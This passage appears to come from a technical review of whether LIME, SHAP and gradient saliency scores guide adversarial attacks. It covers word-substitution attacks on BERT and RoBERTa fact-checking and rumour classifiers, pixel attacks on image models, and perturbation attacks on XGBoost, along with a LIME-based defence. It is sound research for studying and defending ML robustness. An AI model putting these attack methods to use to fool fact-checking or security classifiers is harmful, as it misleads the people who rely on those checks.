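| Fact-checking, BiLSTM | 2,597 | 1,549 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| News credibility, BiLSTM | 1,529 | 666 | 0.891 | 0.903 |
| Rumours, BERT | 16,343 | 5,947 | 0.538 | 0.687 |
| Fact-checking, BERT | 5,520 | 733 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
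| Fact-checking, RoBERTa | 557 | 112 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Covid-19, RoBERTa, wide search | 9,714 | 5,505 | 0.486 | 0.585 |
| Covid-19, RoBERTa, narrow search | 1,858 | 973 | 0.550 | 0.532 |

LIME used more queries than masking in all seven comparisons and scored higher in only three, once by 0.0005. The samples were small, apparently ten texts for the wide search on Covid-19, so the differences in score may be noise. For the final attacks, Fazla and colleagues chose masking in 12 of 15 combinations of task and model.

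Their attack succeeded on about 97% of texts overall, but only 80% against BERT on rumours. Human judges read a sample of the altered texts, almost all from attacks on RoBERTa on fact-checking, and found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The attack replaces words with ones a language model suggests to fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. It can also delete words.

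TextFooler preserved meaning better by restricting replacements to synonyms. When people classified a mixture of original and altered texts, their labels for the two versions agreed on 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. Changes in meaning matter a great deal in fact-checking because they can make a true claim false. A classifier that then changes its answer may be right both times, even though the attack counts as a success.

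## Do high scores mark the places easiest to attack?

TextFooler scores a word by deleting it and attacks by replacing it. Both steps change a whole word, so a word whose deletion strongly changes the classifier's output is a sensible one to replace first. On images under an L∞ limit, scoring and attacking change the image in very different ways, because LIME and SHAP remove whole regions while the attacker may only shift colours slightly.

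### Removal and small changes

A model with two inputs shows how far the effect of removal can differ from the effect of a small change. Let its score be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 30x₂,

and let it answer "yes" when the score is above zero. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the score is 2 and the answer is "yes". With a baseline of zero, removing an input means setting it to zero. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 2, but x₂ is already zero, so removing it changes nothing. SHAP therefore gives x₁ the value 2 and x₂ the value 0. LIME gives the same scores if it uses zero for hidden inputs and has no penalty term.

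| Input | SHAP value | Gradient | Effect of a change of 0.1 | Change needed to reach "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 30 | 3 | 0.067 |

An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.1 can succeed by changing only x₂, but not by changing only x₁. A mask based on the SHAP values would exclude x₂, the only input that works on its own.

The two measures differ because of the baseline. In a linear model, the SHAP value of an input is its weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). An attacker making small changes needs only the weight. Integrated gradients also multiply by this difference, so they too give x₁ the value 2 and x₂ the value 0.

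A different baseline can reverse the ranking. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual black image with an adversarial example and adds up the gradients along the attack's path. In the two-input model, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = −0.1 is an adversarial example with a score of −1.2. With this example as the baseline, the attributions are 0.2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, exactly the effects of changing each input by 0.1. These attributions are well suited to an attacker, but computing them requires an adversarial example, so they cannot guide the search for the first one on the target model.

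Gradients directly measure the effect of small changes, but an attacker needs them for more than one class, as JSMA's score reflects. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows that the direction of an adversarial change depends on two gradient maps, one for the true class and one for its nearest rival. Suppose lightening pixel A raises both classes' scores at a rate of 5, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Lightening pixel B raises the true class's score at a rate of 1 and lowers the rival's at a rate of 4, so darkening B closes the gap at a rate of 5. The map for the true class ranks A first, but only B helps the attacker. Because the adversarial direction depends on these gradients, gradient maps are linked to adversarial changes partly by construction.

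Gradients can also miss the effect of changes that are small but not tiny. XGBoost, a widely used classifier for tables, adds up many small decision trees, so its output moves in steps and is flat between them. If a step lies at 0.5 and an input is at 0.45, the gradient is zero, yet a change of 0.1 crosses the step. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this on a table of phishing websites with 48 columns. One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates gradients by changing each column slightly. Another, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Averaged over limits on the size of the change from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per column, XGBoost's accuracy was 98.0% under ZOO and 36.2% under Square Attack, compared with 98.1% without an attack. Square Attack did better even though it had 150 queries per row at each limit and ZOO had 980. Giving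 ZOO ten times as many steps did not help.

### The duality between explanations and adversarial examples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) establishes a mathematical link between adversarial examples and a different kind of explanation from saliency maps and attribution scores. It defines an explanation of an answer as a minimal set of input values that guarantees this answer, whatever the other inputs are, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees some other answer. A set is minimal if dropping any value would lose the guarantee.

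Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. One explanation of "yes" is that the restaurant has some customers and the expected wait is not over 60 minutes. One counterexample is that the expected wait is over 60 minutes, which conflicts with the second part of the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every explanation conflicts in this way with every counterexample. If some pair did not, a single input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different answers.

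The result has several conditions:

- The model gives exactly one answer to each input.
- Each input takes values from a defined set. Ignatiev and colleagues divide continuous values into intervals.
- Explanations and counterexamples hold over the whole input space, not just for one input.
- Deriving the counterexamples requires the complete set of explanations.
- To turn a counterexample into an adversarial example, the input values must have an order, so that distance has a meaning.

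When these conditions hold, the nearest adversarial example comes from the counterexample closest to the input. The method changes only the parts of the input that conflict with this counterexample.

This can be impractical because it requires every explanation. For example, a classifier might take 784 black-or-white pixels, arranged in 392 pairs, and answer "yes" if every pair contains at least one white pixel. An explanation of "yes" names one white pixel in each pair, so there are 2³⁹² explanations, a number with 119 digits. There are only 392 counterexamples, one for each pair that could be entirely black. Searching directly for counterexamples would be far easier.

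Later work brings the duality closer to the attacker's problem. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version for a single input. Every minimal set of dimensions that guarantees the answer when held fixed shares at least one dimension with every minimal set that can change the answer when free to vary. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves the same when changes to the input are limited to a chosen distance. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that an adversarial example at L0 distance k gives a set of k dimensions whose values can change the answer.

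In the two-input model with a limit of 0.1, fixing x₂ guarantees "yes" because the score cannot fall below 1.8, but fixing x₁ does not guarantee it. x₂ is therefore the only explanation, although its SHAP value is zero. In the earlier 4 × 4 image, changing pixels 6 and 16 together was the only way to fool the classifier, so fixing either one guarantees the answer. Pixel 16 is therefore an explanation by itself, although it had the lowest score of the 16 pixels.

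The duality therefore doesn't show whether high SHAP or LIME scores mark weak places. It does imply that any adversarial example within the limit must change at least one dimension in every explanation of this logical kind. VeriX finds such explanations, but its verifier can also search for an adversarial example directly.

### Better maps and better attacks

Some of the experimental evidence for a link comes from transfer attacks. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, tested several saliency methods both as explanations and as part of an attack. To judge an explanation, they deleted pixels from the highest score down and recorded the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is good. They also inserted pixels into a blank image in the same order, which should make the confidence rise quickly.

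The attack used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the models classified correctly, two surrogate models, and an L∞ perturbation limit of 10/255. The table averages the deletion and insertion scores over four models and the attack success rates over six.

| Saliency method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 15.3 | 63.4 | 24.6% |
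| Plain gradient | 16.4 | 61.6 | 59.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 15.3 | 64.0 | 60.2% |
| Variance gradient | 14.5 | 64.3 | 61.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.4 | 66.5 | 67.4% |

Among the four gradient-based methods, those that produce better maps also produce better attacks. The success rate is 8.3 points higher with integrated gradients than with plain gradients. Zhang and colleagues suggest that good maps capture features that different models share.

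RISE is an exception to this pattern. Its maps beat the plain gradient on both tests for three of the four models and had mixed results on the fourth, but attacks based on them succeeded less than half as often. A likely reason is that RISE estimates how important an area is but not whether to make each pixel lighter or darker, which the attack requires and gradients provide.

The comparison may also favour integrated gradients, because Zhang and colleagues inserted each map into Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG), an existing attack whose design already uses that method. Without integrated gradients, the gain over the plain gradient is at most 2 points.

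An accurate copy of the surrogate's gradient does not seem essential either. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the gradients by adding random noise to the image and observing the output. In a separate test, the estimates had a cosine similarity of at most 0.385 with the true gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction. Using estimated gradients in integrated gradients still raised the average attack success rate from 67.4% to 69.2%. Averaging over noisy copies probably removes quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share.

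All these attacks are allowed to change every pixel, so the experiment tests whether a map supplies good directions, not whether an attacker limited to part of the image should choose the highest-scoring part.

Jalwana and colleagues test location more directly by confining changes to high-scoring regions, but they also assume a link between saliency and vulnerability. They argue that adversarial attacks and saliency maps have the same objective, and they use attacks to check whether a map is sound. If a map is chosen because it matches adversarial changes, it is not independent evidence that high-scoring places are easier to attack.

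Other experiments suggest that weak places tend to cluster. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) maps the effect of small changes instead of removal and finds that the most vulnerable areas lie mainly in or around the object. It also uses these maps to place successful one-pixel attacks. However, its examples are a few images chosen for high sensitivity.

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) offers a larger test of location. The attack searches for one pixel and a new colour that together fool the network. The paper then applies the same change at another position, in two sets of results:

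| Pixel changed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The one the attack chose | 59% | 33% |
| A nearby pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

An attack's success clearly depends on which pixel it changes, and neighbouring pixels are often vulnerable together, which helps a search that groups them. But the search that found the vulnerable pixels used no attribution scores. The test also kept the same colour when it moved the change to another pixel, so attacks on random pixels might have succeeded more often with a colour chosen for each one.

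### Finding an attack after it has happened

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether explanations can locate a change that has already fooled a classifier. They divided 112 of their own photographs into segments by colour. For each photograph, they tried to make Inception-v3 output the label "wolf spider" by changing only one segment at a time, for up to ten of the largest segments. They kept the 608 adversarial examples that succeeded.

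For each example, Göpfert and colleagues compared the altered segment with the highest-scoring pixels from LIME and from two gradient methods. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of pixels the two sets share divided by the number in either set, which is the ratio that mIoU averages over classes. If each set has 1,000 pixels and they share 600, the index is 600 / 1,400, or 0.43. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 on each of 12,160 combinations of example and explanation size. The average rank was 1.36 for LIME, 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for plain gradients. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that all three methods did clearly better than chance.

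LIME had an advantage unrelated to the classifier, because the altered areas were connected patches of similar colour and LIME also selects whole patches of this kind, called superpixels. The gradient methods selected separate pixels. Averaging the gradients over LIME's superpixels before comparing the methods would have removed this advantage.

More importantly, the scores come from the altered photograph and explain the model's wrong answer. In the two-input model, x₂ has a SHAP value of 0 before the attack. After the attacker changes x₂ to −0.1, its SHAP value is −3, larger in magnitude than x₁'s 2. An investigator who explained the altered input would correctly identify x₂, but an attacker who explained the original would have started with x₁. LIME's success in finding past attacks is therefore weak evidence that it can help an attacker choose what to change.

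Göpfert and colleagues chose segments by size, without using any scores, and still had 608 successful attacks, an average of 5.4 per photograph. This suggests that many parts of an image were vulnerable at the attack strength they used. They could have tested whether scores help find these parts by scoring the original photographs and comparing the segments where attacks succeeded with those where they failed, but they do not report the scores or locations of the failed segments.

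### Scores that depend on how they are computed

LIME's scores depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall, so they can change while the model stays the same, which makes them less useful as a guide. Suppose a small mark adds 0.4 to the classifier's confidence and another region adds 0.2. If one superpixel contains the whole mark, that superpixel ranks first. If the boundaries divide the mark equally among four superpixels, each scores about 0.1 and ranks below the other region. An attacker using only the top superpixel would then overlook the mark.

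*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) notes this weakness in both LIME and SHAP when they are applied to images. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) adds that noise can change the boundaries and that patterns such as zebra stripes can produce poor ones. It lets a person outline the objects by hand, which is practical for checking a medical model but less so for attacking thousands of images.

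Even when a region is well drawn, an attacker cannot tell from its importance score alone which kind of edit to try. Hryniewska and colleagues edited a photograph of a skin lesion that a classifier had labelled a mole with 54.79% confidence. Recolouring the lesion changed the label to benign keratosis, with 99.80% confidence, while enlarging it changed the label to melanoma, with 52.86% confidence.

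Hatakeyama and colleagues address part of this problem by covering random parts of the image with several colours instead of only black, and scoring each colour separately. The score of a pixel for colour k is the average confidence when k covers the pixel minus the average confidence when nothing covers it. For a stop sign, the red map stands out around the edge of the sign. These scores are closer to what an attacker needs when an L0 limit allows a few pixels to take any colour, but the masks still cover much more of the image than the attacker may change.

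Some saliency maps barely depend on the model. Hatakeyama and colleagues cite tests in which certain gradient-based methods gave almost the same map whatever the network's weights were, and behaved much like edge detectors. A search guided by such a map relies mostly on information from the image, even though computing the map requires access to the model.

### Explanations that mislead on purpose

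Someone can also change the scores deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which adversarial changes produced arbitrary attribution maps while leaving the prediction almost the same. The input is about as easy to misclassify as before, but the map now highlights different parts of it.

The model's owner can do something similar. Slack and colleagues (summarised by Hryniewska and colleagues) exploited the unnatural look of LIME's altered copies to make a biased classifier look fair. The classifier still gave biased answers on ordinary inputs, but its explanations looked innocuous. A service could use the same trick to direct an attacker to a region that doesn't affect its real predictions. XSub would be especially vulnerable because it relies on the service's explanations without checking them.

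### Scores that drift during an attack

Scores computed on the original input may become outdated as the attack changes that input. In the two-input model, each change of 0.1 in x₂ moves its SHAP value by 3, so x₂'s score overtakes x₁'s before x₂ has changed by 0.1. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) finds that PGD spreads the high scores over the image and destroys the true class's Grad-CAM map, while attacks that change only a few pixels distort the maps differently.

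Rajhans and Khawarev propose an index for this drift. If D(ε) is the average absolute change in the SHAP scores at limit ε, their Explainability Stability Index is

ESI = 1 − (average of D(ε) / D(ε_max) over all limits up to ε_max).

The index is 0.5 if the drift grows in a straight line with the limit and close to 0 if the scores reach their full drift at the smallest limit. Across four cybersecurity data sets, it ranged from 0.056 to 0.159 for XGBoost and from 0.140 to 0.287 for random forests, which average many decision trees. ZOO barely changed XGBoost's predictions on three of these data sets, so Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to change a model's predictions can still distort its explanation.

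That conclusion is plausible, but the index measures only how early the scores drift, not how far. Because it divides by D(ε_max), the result is the same whether the scores drift by 0.001 or by 1. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten evenly spaced limits, starting at zero. If they averaged drift the same way as accuracy, a model whose scores had fully drifted by the first limit above zero would get 0.056, which is exactly XGBoost's lowest result. On that data set, shifting each column by about 0.033 standard deviations seems to have moved the scores as far as any larger shift did.

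The difference between the two types of model is also uncertain. On one data set, repeating the test with five random seeds gave a difference of 0.025 with an uncertainty of 0.082.

Their earlier results for a small neural network are more useful to an attacker. On the phishing data, the columns with the largest gradients also had the SHAP scores that changed the most. This is always true in a linear model, because changing an input by δ changes its SHAP value by wᵢδ. How fast a score changes can therefore be a better sign of weakness than how high it is. But measuring this takes more queries than computing the scores once, and an attacker who is changing the inputs anyway could watch the classifier's confidence directly.

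### A defence that separates importance from sensitivity

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to decide which parts of an image a classifier should rely on less. They flag an input dimension as spurious if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- Its LIME score is high, but a reference network does not treat it as important.
- Its gradient is large, again without support from the reference network.
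- Its LIME score varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image.

These conditions treat a high score and high sensitivity as different properties. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues also define a measure of agreement between the two, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the absolute LIME scores. In the two-input model, the gradient is (2, 30) and the scores are (2, 0), so the cosine is 2 / √904 = 0.07, close to the minimum of 0 for two lists without negative numbers. The researchers describe low agreement as a sign of vulnerability but report no measured values, so the study doesn't show how often LIME and gradients select the same pixels in real images.

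Wang, Nayyem and colleagues' defence masks the dimensions LIME flags, penalises large gradients there, and trains the network on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.01, it raised accuracy under PGD from 44.06% to 71.41%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 23.06% to 41.96%. Adversarial training alone usually produces large gains over an undefended network, so these results do not show what LIME contributed. The researchers mention testing the components separately but report no figures for a version without LIME.

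They also offer a proof that suppressing the flagged dimensions increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The proof assumes that the gradients in those dimensions are small and then leaves them out. Under an L∞ limit, however, an attacker can change all the dimensions at once, so small gradients add up. Three thousand dimensions with a gradient of 0.001 each are as useful to an attacker as one with a gradient of 3. The proof's formula can therefore overstate the safe distance.

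### Guided, random and reversed orders

The most direct test would search each image three times, once from the highest score down, once from the lowest score up, and once in random order. Everything else, including the query budget, would stay the same.

Suppose that an image has 1,024 pixels, that changing one of them fools the classifier, and that testing a pixel takes eight queries. The table shows the average number of queries needed to find this pixel.

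| Where the weak pixel lies in the ranking | Highest first | Random | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere | 4,100 | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Somewhere in the top 102 | 412 | 4,100 | 7,788 |

The reversed order helps separate the effect of the scores from other effects of sorting. High-scoring pixels often lie close together, as do low-scoring ones, and changing neighbouring pixels one after another may itself help the search. If both sorted orders beat the random one, this clustering would be a more likely explanation than the scores.

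None of the works discussed here reports all three orders at an equal budget. The GreedyPixel experiments come closest, since they compare guided with random orders and change nothing else. The guided orders did better. However, they came from gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes, so the result does not apply to LIME or SHAP.

TextFooler ranks words by the effect of removing them, and this ranking beat a random choice of words, but the two versions used different stopping rules. The DeepGame comparison changed both the guide and the search method, so it does not separate their effects. Superpixel Attack used no attribution scores.

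Saliency Attack succeeded less often when confined to the background than on the main object. This is the closest test of targeting low-scoring regions first, but it used visual salience, so it doesn't show how an attack would fare if it started with the regions that LIME or SHAP scored lowest.
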